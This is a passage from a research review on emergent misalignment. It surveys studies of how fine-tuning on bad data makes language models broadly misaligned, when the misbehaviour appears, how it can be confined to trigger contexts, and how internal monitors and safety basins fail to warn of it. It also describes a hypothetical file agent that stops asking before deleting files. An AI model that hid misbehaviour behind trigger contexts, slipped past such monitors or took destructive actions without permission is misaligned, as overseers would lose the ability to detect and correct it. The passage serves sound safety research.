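To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations as a mixture of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning on incorrect answers had strengthened them and tested the top 1,000. They added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and subtracted the most promising ones from the misaligned copies' activations to see whether the misbehaviour stopped.

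Ten features controlled the behaviour most strongly. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. The change in this feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fields the team examined.

They then varied the share of incorrect examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, but only at 75% in the code experiment. The toxic persona feature rose substantially with only 5% incorrect examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

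This is some of the best evidence that an internal measure can change before behaviour does, but it comes from comparing separate finished models, each trained on a different share of bad data. The feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behaviour does. Whether it also rises earlier within a single training run remains open. The result would be most relevant to a system like the file agent if its developer retrained it on feedback that got slightly worse each time. The feature might then give a warning while the agent still passed its tests.

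The developer would have to know which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues found theirs using models that were already misaligned and questions that revealed the misalignment. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, so someone reading through those might have spotted it. But they describe their case as relatively straightforward because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

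The dose of bad data can also be measured by the number of bad examples, rather than their share of the training set. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, only on bad advice. The full set of 5,900 bad career answers produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. A random 5% of the set, about 295 answers, produced roughly the same rate, while 1% produced very little misalignment.

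The apparent threshold between 59 and 295 examples may partly reflect the amount of training, because at 16 examples per update, 59 examples gave the model only about four updates. When the researchers repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect. In Wang and colleagues' health experiment, by contrast, about 300 bad answers among 5,700 good ones left the misalignment score at zero. The models and judges differed, but the comparison suggests that good examples can suppress the effect that the same number of bad examples would have alone.

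The choice of bad examples also matters. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it makes to the weights with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the data they selected. Removing the least influential fifth of the full set raised the rate from 45% to almost 55%. A developer who tracks only the share of bad feedback could therefore see a large change in behaviour while that share stays the same.

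The most abrupt result from varying the amount of training data comes from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements (sycophancy). They had this copy generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a well-behaved copy on them. With 250 sequences, the second copy became sycophantic about 94% of the time, a rise of more than 50 percentage points. Using more sequences changed this rate by only about ten points either way.

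Vir and Bhatnagar call this a sharp phase transition, but they tested only seven doses: 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 sequences. The rise could have been spread over the whole range between 100 and 250. Their judge was also weak, since it was a small model that measures how similar two sentences are and might easily rate "yes, the Earth is flat" as close to "no, the Earth isn't flat". The copy's scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities worsened progressively as the number of sequences grew. The experiment is a reason to look for a threshold using more closely spaced doses and a better judge, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

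### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

A model can also score zero because testers asked in the wrong context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models the eight usual questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the request look a little like the coding examples.

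| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the coding instruction, models trained on 5% insecure code show some misalignment, and most of the effect is present at 20%. Misalignment on the plain questions is almost absent up to 90% insecure code, then clear in a model trained on insecure code alone. Results from the plain questions alone would therefore look like a sharp threshold near the top of the scale. This apparent threshold is the point at which misbehaviour spreads to ordinary conversation, well after it has become common in a narrower setting.

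The difference in good data may explain why these models passed the plain test at 90% when Wang and colleagues' models failed at 75%. Wang and colleagues mixed the insecure code with secure code, so the good and bad examples looked alike. The good data for these models was ordinary conversation, which looks nothing like a coding task, so it was easier for them to learn to misbehave only when coding.

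The difference between contexts can be subtle. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes contained fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same kind of split in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical data. With the trigger that marked the bad examples, between 18.5% and 22.8% of the model's answers were misaligned, however much benign data the training included. Without the trigger, at most 0.5% were.

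This also changes how to read one of the original controls, in which Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. When Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same training and put the test questions in a classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o.

Averages hide sharper changes on individual questions, as they did with the file agent's requests. With the coding instruction, the overall rate of misalignment rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased, but on some questions misalignment appeared abruptly past a certain share. On others, including one that offers the model a single wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the team trained six models at each of three shares, and the difference between peak and trough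 was larger than chance would explain.

### When misbehaviour appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code in runs of about 40 updates, saving checkpoints throughout. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the coding task the model had learned and compared its alignment with that of a copy trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint at which their alignment did not differ significantly from the copy's. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by update 8, when its alignment was still close to normal, and its alignment fell sharply after that.

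On this evidence, overtraining adds broad misbehaviour after the model has learned the narrow skill. Schreiber and Goldstein cite supporting work by Arnold and Lörch, in which alignment worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If this held generally, a developer could avoid broad misbehaviour by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the skill.

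But "safe" here means only that the difference had a p-value of at least 0.05, so a noisy comparison can easily count as safe. At the end of one run, a base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.34 points worse than its secure counterpart on a ten-point scale, yet counted as unaffected because the p-value was 0.205. A smaller gap of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B was significant. Some of the delay before misalignment may therefore be the time a real difference takes to become detectable.

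The late onset also depends on the subject. All 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on reckless medical advice, and on average the last safe checkpoint came after only 38.6% of the improvement in training loss. No model stayed safe past 90%. Percentages from the code and medical experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the code experiment measured progress by skill and the medical one by loss. The medical test also overlaps with the training, since reckless advice to patients is an example of the harm the test measures. Untruthfulness, which is further from the medical task, appeared later, after an average of 88% of the improvement.

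Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on flawed medical or mathematical data and tested it every two updates to examine the start of training more closely. In the medical runs, the model began to make up facts at update 2. Its score for "evil", meaning an intent to harm or manipulate, started to rise at updates 14 to 16. By update 20, the score had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly flawed data and 47 with strongly flawed data.

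The team proposes hallucination, or making up facts, as an early warning and reports that it appears 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour. This doesn't fit the onset times. With a checkpoint every two updates, that lead would be 36 to 44 updates, but the evil score was already high at update 20. The two onsets are 12 to 14 updates apart, or six or seven checkpoints.

Hallucination also gave a false alarm in the mathematical runs, where it rose above 60 while the evil score stayed below 0.75. A model that learns from incorrect medical answers will state false things, so the early signal may show little more than that the model is learning its task. *Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges in its abstract that the order of events varies by subject, but still concludes that misalignment "evolves gradually with detectable precursor signals". The word "gradually" is questionable, because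 the rise from almost nothing to 31 or 47 points took only about six updates in a run of more than 400.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a much smoother pattern when they plotted alignment against training loss instead of time. In most of their experiments with Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4, the average score s on a scale of 0 to 100 followed roughly

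s = a + b ln L

where L is the model's loss on its narrow task and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each time the loss halves, the score falls by the same amount, b ln 2. Some experiments showed more fluctuation, and in others the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. Changing the schedule of learning rates made little difference. On 320 questions about harmful topics, no run scored more than about two points better than another that had learned the task less well.

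Alignment can change smoothly with loss and still drop suddenly over time. If the loss halves every ten updates, the formula makes the alignment score fall in a straight line, but if most of the drop in loss happens within six updates, so does most of the drop in the score. An overseer who plotted behaviour against loss might therefore see a steady trend in the same run where someone who plotted it against updates saw a sudden change. The plot against updates matters more to the file agent's owner, who experiences the change in days and updates, but the plot against loss could help a developer predict how far the change will go.

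### Sharp changes and sharp cut-offs

Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores it below a fixed threshold, which can make a gradual decline in scores look abrupt. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily during fine-tuning.

| Average score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.003% |
| 75 | 0.1% |
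| 60 | 2.3% |
| 45 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

The average falls by 30 points before the misalignment rate reaches 3%. The rate then rises to 50% as the average falls another 30 points. A tester who recorded only the rate would date the onset to the second half of the decline.

How much this happens in practice depends on how judges spread their scores. If every answer got either 0 or 100, the average would fall in exact proportion to the misalignment rate, and the cut-off would cause no distortion. Real judges also give scores in between. In Schreiber and Goldstein's check of 100 answers, one judge gave the lowest or highest possible score 81% of the time and another 39%.

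They also found that average scores and a cut-off identified the same seven of 23 combinations of model and run as misaligned. Paulo and colleagues say that using average scores or a slightly different cut-off wouldn't qualitatively change their findings. Emergent misalignment therefore isn't merely an artefact of the cut-off. But both checks compare finished models, so they don't show that the rate and the average rise at the same speed during training.

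Another problem is that the coherence filter can lower the misalignment rate as training succeeds. Cundy notes that models which learn the insecure-code task better tend to write more of their answers as code, which the judge generally marks as incoherent, so those answers are not counted. Cundy varied the capacity of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original ones stay fixed, and found the most misalignment at a medium capacity. But the rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, so the peak could easily be an artefact of the test.

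The evidence for a sharp onset is strongest where researchers used average scores and closely spaced checkpoints. The rise in Park and colleagues' medical runs and the fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment after update 8 were both measured this way, and both look abrupt without a cut-off. The dose results are weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues used a stricter cut-off than Betley and colleagues. Their 25% and 75% are the doses at which misbehaviour became visible under that cut-off, and the underlying change may have begun at a lower dose. Dubiński and colleagues' results with a coding instruction showed directly how much a standard test can miss.

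### Disputed warning signs inside the model

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that estimates a model's misalignment rate from its activations. They first found directions in activation space for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along these directions, and used this to estimate the current rate. The monitor raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6%.

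On held-out fine-tuning data, the activation monitor missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 5 of 251 safe ones. A similar monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. But the activation monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the rate of the behaviour crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards.

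This does not prove that no earlier signal exists. The team trained the monitor to estimate present misbehaviour, not to predict future misbehaviour. They also checked only every ten updates, so they would have missed a shorter lead. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold, so a few may have been early rather than wrong. The experiment does show that a measure can track misalignment very accurately without giving advance warning of it.

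Nghiem and colleagues also found that the size of an internal change is a poor guide to danger. They fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In a Llama model, the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time after safe training. The monitor could usually tell the two cases apart by the pattern across all seven traits, but it didn't transfer reliably to new models. On a larger Qwen model, one version of the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team recalibrated it.

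Turner and colleagues had reported that the weights of a small adapter turn sharply in a new direction as the model becomes misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. They saw one such turn, at around update 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. In later rounds they saw many smaller turns, whether the model was becoming better or worse. The size of the updates was no more reliable as a signal of changing behaviour.

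This counts against the two measures they tracked, in one family of models. It doesn't refute the toxic persona result, which concerns activations and compares doses. The two studies differ on how much to trust any single internal signature, and the evidence so far favours caution.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a method close to Wang and colleagues' to find the features that controlled misalignment in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They then penalised the model during fine-tuning whenever those features grew stronger. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% and barely affected how well the model learned its narrow task. But when fine-tuning went on much longer, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. An overseer who watched only the original features could have concluded that the model was still safe.

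### How quickly good examples reverse it

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples brought the misalignment score down to 0.1%. Good health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, bringing the score down to 0.5%. Undoing the change took far fewer examples than causing it, the opposite of hysteresis. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

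Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after which the model seemed lastingly harder to misalign, but both results came largely from a difference in answer length. Forty safe financial answers removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, however. When the team matched their lengths, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Fast reversals in other experiments need the same check before anyone attributes them to the model's values.

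A reversal can also look complete on standard tests when it isn't. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its misalignment rate fell to about 0.1% on the ordinary questions, but with the coding instruction it was still 0.41%, compared with zero for a model never trained on insecure code. The remaining misalignment was small but concentrated in two of the eight questions.

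Stopping training before misbehaviour appears can still leave a model changed. Schreiber and Goldstein took Qwen3-235B at its last safe checkpoint and added instructions such as telling it to be evil. Between 43% and 48% of its answers were then misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for a copy trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 at its safe checkpoint was much closer to its own copy trained on secure code. In Qwen's case, much of the change seems to have happened before the ordinary test could detect it. If the file agent had picked up bad habits in this way, its developer would do better to restore a checkpoint from before the bad feedback began than the last one that passed the test.

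## Experiments that move a model's weights step by step

In a fine-tuning experiment, the training data determine how the weights change. Researchers can also choose the change themselves, increase it in small increments and test the model after each one. This is the most direct way to find out whether a gradual change in weights produces a gradual change in behaviour.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They drew a random number for every weight and scaled these numbers so that, in each layer, their overall size matched that of the layer's own weights. This gives a direction d, and the altered model has the weights

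θ(α) = θ + αd

where θ stands for the original weights. At α = 0.1, each layer has changed by 10% of its own size. The team varied α between −0.5 and 0.5 and gave each altered copy 80 harmful requests. They recorded the attack success rate, the share of requests that the copy did not refuse.

All four models kept refusing while α was small. Past a certain distance they stopped, and the change looked abrupt. Peng and colleagues call the flat region around the original weights a safety basin. General ability seemed to change more gradually. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 2's scores in two subjects were highest a short distance away from the original weights.

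The altered copies still worked in some respects. At α = −0.25 along one direction, Llama 2 solved an arithmetic problem but also started writing a tutorial on making and spreading viruses. At the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused to write the tutorial but failed the arithmetic problem.

### How much of the step comes from the test

Peng and colleagues detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, so any answer without such a phrase counted as a successful attack. Beyond an α of about 0.4 in either direction, Llama 2 no longer wrote fluently, and at 0.5 it answered the virus request with a meaningless string of words. The outermost part of the "unsafe" region therefore contains broken models rather than models that comply with harmful requests. The step itself came while the model was still fluent, so the loss of fluency doesn't explain it. The team also found basins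 when they classified the answers with a separate model, Llama Guard 2, and when they used a second set of harmful requests.

Other features of the test could have made the step look steeper. Near-deterministic decoding removed the occasional violations that would have shown a margin shrinking. The 80 requests were all blatantly harmful, so their margins may have been similar and may have reversed at about the same distance. The team tested only about 20 values of α, roughly 0.05 apart, which is too coarse to distinguish a vertical drop from a steep slope.

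Small changes to the weights had more effect on requests where the model only slightly preferred one response to another. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and four worked on the original Llama 2. Slight random changes to the weights made some copies much safer against these prompts. Six prompts are very few, but the result suggests that the flat region exists only for requests where the model's preference is already strong.

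In the most informative replication, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found safety basins in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, a newer Mistral model and three models that also read images. They also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, as long as they scored each answer as right or wrong. When they used a score based on the model's probabilities, the curve for Qwen2.5-7B was smooth. They attribute the gradual decline in ability that Peng and colleagues saw to that kind of scoring. The apparent contrast between sudden loss of safety and gradual loss of ability may therefore come largely from the choice of measure, as it did with many "emergent" abilities.

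Even with right-or-wrong scoring, the edge of a basin can slope. These are Qwen2.5-7B's coding scores as the random change grew:

| Size of change (thousandths) | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 5.5 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 |

The model lost 0.14 over the first two thirds of this distance and 0.74 over the last third. Most of the loss was abrupt, but a tester who asked enough questions would have noticed the earlier decline.

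Chen and colleagues argue that basins are more than a product of thresholds, because altered copies of Qwen reworded their refusals but still refused. This shows that the decision to refuse is more stable than the exact words, but a threshold would produce the same pattern if the margin between refusing and complying were large.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with a graded safety score along random directions. A related test, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removed growing numbers of weights and measured harmfulness on a graded scale. In models with alignment training, harmfulness fell sharply while accuracy on trivia questions barely changed. In their counterparts without that training, reducing harmfulness lowered accuracy more. This suggests that safety-related behaviour can change a great deal while ability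 stays nearly constant, even on a graded measure. But the experiment compares harmfulness with ability, not with the number of weights removed, so it doesn't show that harmfulness drops suddenly as more weights are removed.

Model size also matters. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, whose scores changed smoothly. The basin of the 32-billion-weight version was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight version. Larger models may therefore tolerate more random change to their weights, but their behaviour also shows less of that change before they reach the basin's edge.

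### What the VISAGE score predicts

Peng and colleagues turned the basin into a single number called VISAGE. If S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, the score is the average of

100 − S(α)

over copies altered by different amounts along three random directions. A higher score means that the altered copies stayed safer. The formula leaves out copies with an attack success rate of 100%, so a perfectly safe basin with vertical walls would score 100 however narrow it was. The team accordingly describes VISAGE as a measure of average depth and leaves width to later work.

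They proposed that the score measures how risky it is to fine-tune a model, and tested this on two models by training them on small sets of harmful examples. The attack success rates below are for 520 requests:

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

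The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but with only two models, the score had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The difference also had little practical use, since ten examples were enough to make both unsafe.

Later results don't support a simple ranking either. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured VISAGE with 100 random directions and got 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned both models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from a harmless set of instructions. The attack success rate rose to 12.7% for Qwen and 9.8% for Llama, so Qwen ended up less safe despite its higher VISAGE score. They set the range of α separately for each model, which makes scores for different models hard to compare. VISAGE is probably more useful for comparing versions of one model,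 as *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) does when it compares methods for repairing safety after fine-tuning.

The score also depends on the system prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the default prompt from an earlier version of Mistral 7B, the model's score fell from 74 to 21. An agent's stored memories enter its prompt, so changing them might shrink the basin even if the weights stay the same.

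### Why direction matters more than distance

Training on ten harmful examples can change a model's behaviour in ways that a much larger random change to its weights does not, because training moves the weights in a specific direction. Chen and colleagues put the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin at about 251, equivalent to random noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights (0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251). Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions moved the model by at most 3.14, and a short run on harmful examples moved it by only 0.071.

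The harmful run moved the model far less in total than the random noise did, but the noise was spread over billions of directions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, noise of this size typically moves the model by only 0.003. The harmful run moved it about 24 times as far along its own direction. A model can therefore lose its safety while still appearing to be deep inside the basin.

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen along directions that real training had taken. Along the direction of an official update trained on data similar to the original, the basin looked much like the one along random directions. It was narrower and steeper along the direction of ordinary instruction training. Along the direction of harmful training, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. They then compared the training directions for insecure and secure code,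 using examples from the original emergent misalignment experiment. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure direction, but the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both. This is consistent with a model becoming misaligned without becoming less capable, although the safety test measured only refusals.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "narrow safety basin". The paper defines the alignment direction as the difference between a model's weights with and without alignment training. Llama 2 stayed safe over a long distance along this direction but lost safety after a small move in a harmful one. The safe range along the alignment direction is also limited, because moving back far enough leads to the unaligned model. The paper also reports that the harmful and alignment directions are almost perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence because almost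 any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions.

Their training method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + λ‖u‖²

where u is the part of the update that lies outside the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on sets of 1,000 examples with different shares of harmful ones:

| Share of harmful examples | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, AsFT |
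|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 6.0% |

Both methods were about equally accurate on the intended task. Under ordinary fine-tuning, harmful answers increased unevenly with the dose, but there was no single dose at which safety vanished.

Chen and colleagues also apply a theorem that gives the kind of limit the argument for gradual warning needs. If a developer adds random noise of size σ to the weights before using a model, its average score on a test can change by at most

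1 / (√(2π) σ)

per unit of distance, whatever the direction. With σ = 0.003 this is about 133, so a move of 0.0075 could in principle take the score from 100% to zero. The harmful run, the shortest they measured, went more than nine times that far. The limit holds, but it is too loose to guarantee any warning.

Training can also enter a dangerous direction gradually. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions in weight space, and that damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move along them. If fine-tuning pushes the weights along these directions from the start, the distance grows in proportion to time t, and the damage in proportion to t². If fine-tuning starts perpendicular to them, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path towards them. The distance then grows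 in proportion to t², and the damage in proportion to t⁴.

If the damage from fine-tuning grows as t⁴, where t is the number of updates, then in a run of 100 updates the first 50 do about 6% of the damage and the last 20 do 59%. Springer and colleagues conclude that what looks like sudden failure is "actually a smooth quartic". An overseer with a graded measure of the damage could in principle see it accelerating before the model started to comply with harmful requests.

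The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned. The team's experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When training adjusted all the weights, the overlap between the update and those directions usually separated dangerous training sets from safe ones, but it did not do so reliably for small adapters. The experiments didn't test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

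### Keeping continued training inside the basin

A system that keeps learning has to stay safe through repeated updates. Bach and colleagues tried to achieve this by selecting the training examples. They calculated the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the weights, and trained only on the 20% of examples closest to the median. The largest gradients tended to come from examples with very short answers, because the models usually gave much longer ones.

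They trained three models on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the checkpoints:

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Selection helped much more than training on less data, though it required 51% more computation. Even with selection, the models became less safe than they had been. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% before training to 10.2% after.

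The results also suggest that safety can decline by degrees, rather than being intact inside the basin and absent outside it. After training on the general instructions alone, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate was 5.8%, 12.7% or 18.4%, depending on which examples the team chose. A developer could easily have seen any of these increases with 520 test requests, so partial loss of safety can be visible well before complete loss during ordinary training.

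All these basins concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. The file agent could keep refusing to help with crimes but stop asking before it deletes files. To test for this, its developer could adapt Chen and colleagues' method by extending a line from the released weights through the current ones and measuring how often copies further along it ask permission. If copies only slightly beyond the current weights stopped asking, the developer would have reason to halt the updates. If they kept asking, that would be weaker evidence that further updates were safe, because later feedback could push the weights in another direction.

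## Persona switching inside language models

The persona-selection hypothesis holds that a language model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, that later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and that a fairly small change can select another. It predicts that refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and asking before deleting a file will often change together because they belong to one character, although a model could lose them one at a time. If this is right, a slow change in weights could replace the file agent's whole way of working instead of weakening a single habit.

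### From simulated characters to persona selection

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model has to represent what a character wants to predict what that character does next. In 2022 several writers, including the pseudonymous janus, began to distinguish the model from the characters it writes. This view became known as simulator theory. It treats the model as something like the laws of physics, in that the model can produce an honest doctor or a liar without being either.

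The theory soon led to a prediction of sudden change. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), named after the rival of Nintendo's hero Luigi, argued that training a chatbot to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. One reason it gave was that rules often appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Another was that reversing a few traits in a full description of a hero turns it into a description of the villain.

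The post also claims that the villains are attractors, meaning that a model that starts playing one tends to keep playing it. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* treats this stronger claim separately, as the "collapse conjecture". The post argues that a villain can pretend to be polite but a polite character has no reason to pretend to be a villain, so one hostile answer rules out the polite character, while no number of polite answers rules out the villain. As evidence, the post cites published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again.

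Commenters tested this reasoning with a toy example. Suppose the hero always outputs A, the villain outputs A or B with equal probability, and the model starts out evenly divided between them. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the hero. The chance of seeing no B in n outputs is

1/2 + (1/2)^(n+1)

The chance that a conversation has not yet turned never falls below one half, so half of all conversations never turn. But if the model can see only its last ten outputs, the villain's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so B has a chance of at least 1 in 2,050 at every step. A switch is then certain to happen eventually, after about 2,000 outputs on average. The author accepted much of this and conceded that switches aren't inevitable in real models, which can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly. The author also wondered whether "attractor" was the right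 term.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, later published a version of the theory that doesn't depend on opposites. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they treat each training example as evidence about the assistant. They ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request, and predict that training will make the assistant more like that character. A programmer who slips security flaws into code without a warning is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, so training on such code favours malicious characters. This would explain emergent misalignment, and why it largely disappears when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, since the same code is then evidence of following instructions.

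Steady evidence can change the favoured character quickly. Suppose a model initially favours a helpful character over a malicious one by 1,000 to 1, and each bad example is three times as likely to come from the malicious one. After n examples, the odds in favour of the malicious character are

3^n / 1,000

Its probability is 7.5% after four examples, 42% after six and 87% after eight. Real fine-tuning is much less efficient, and experiments on emergent misalignment typically used thousands of bad examples. But the mathematics is the same as for the file agent's margin, where a steady change in the log odds produced a steep change in behaviour. Here, though, many behaviours depend on the same odds, so they would change at about the same time.

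Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. One extreme view is that the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the assistant, a role it could drop. The opposite view is that the model is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the character. An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters, which they call a router. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might try one character after another until one works. Such a model could switch characters abruptly even if each character's values stayed the same.

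The evidence so far is inconclusive. Outside the chat format, Claude models mostly continue text much as a model fresh from pretraining would, which counts against hidden goals. In one test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the model got a probability puzzle or a request for help poisoning a city's water. It chose the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The version that had only been through pretraining showed no such preference across many variants of the test, so the assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user.

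### How to compute a persona direction

Researchers can look for characters in a model's activations. They prompt the model to play one character, average its activations over many answers, and do the same for a contrasting character. The persona direction is the difference:

v = average of h for character A − average of h for character B

where h stands for the activations at some layer of the network. If a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 1) for a helpful assistant and (2, 3) for a villain, the direction from villain to assistant would be (3, −2). A real layer has thousands.

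To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this direction while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

Setting α to 1 moves the villain's average activations exactly onto the assistant's. A negative α pushes activations the other way. Researchers can also measure how far activations lie along the direction between the two averages, without changing them.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, identified activation vectors for single traits in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. From a description of a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, the team generated prompts that encouraged or discouraged it, and used the contrast in the model's activations to compute a vector. Adding that vector made the models show the trait. Instructions, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning all moved activations along the same vectors, so the vectors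 could be used to detect changes in character caused by training. The team also proposed adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning, so that training would shift the weights less in that direction.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what keeps a model in its usual character. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters, from editors and lawyers to jesters and ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations for every character it played convincingly. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary answers minus the mean of these character averages.

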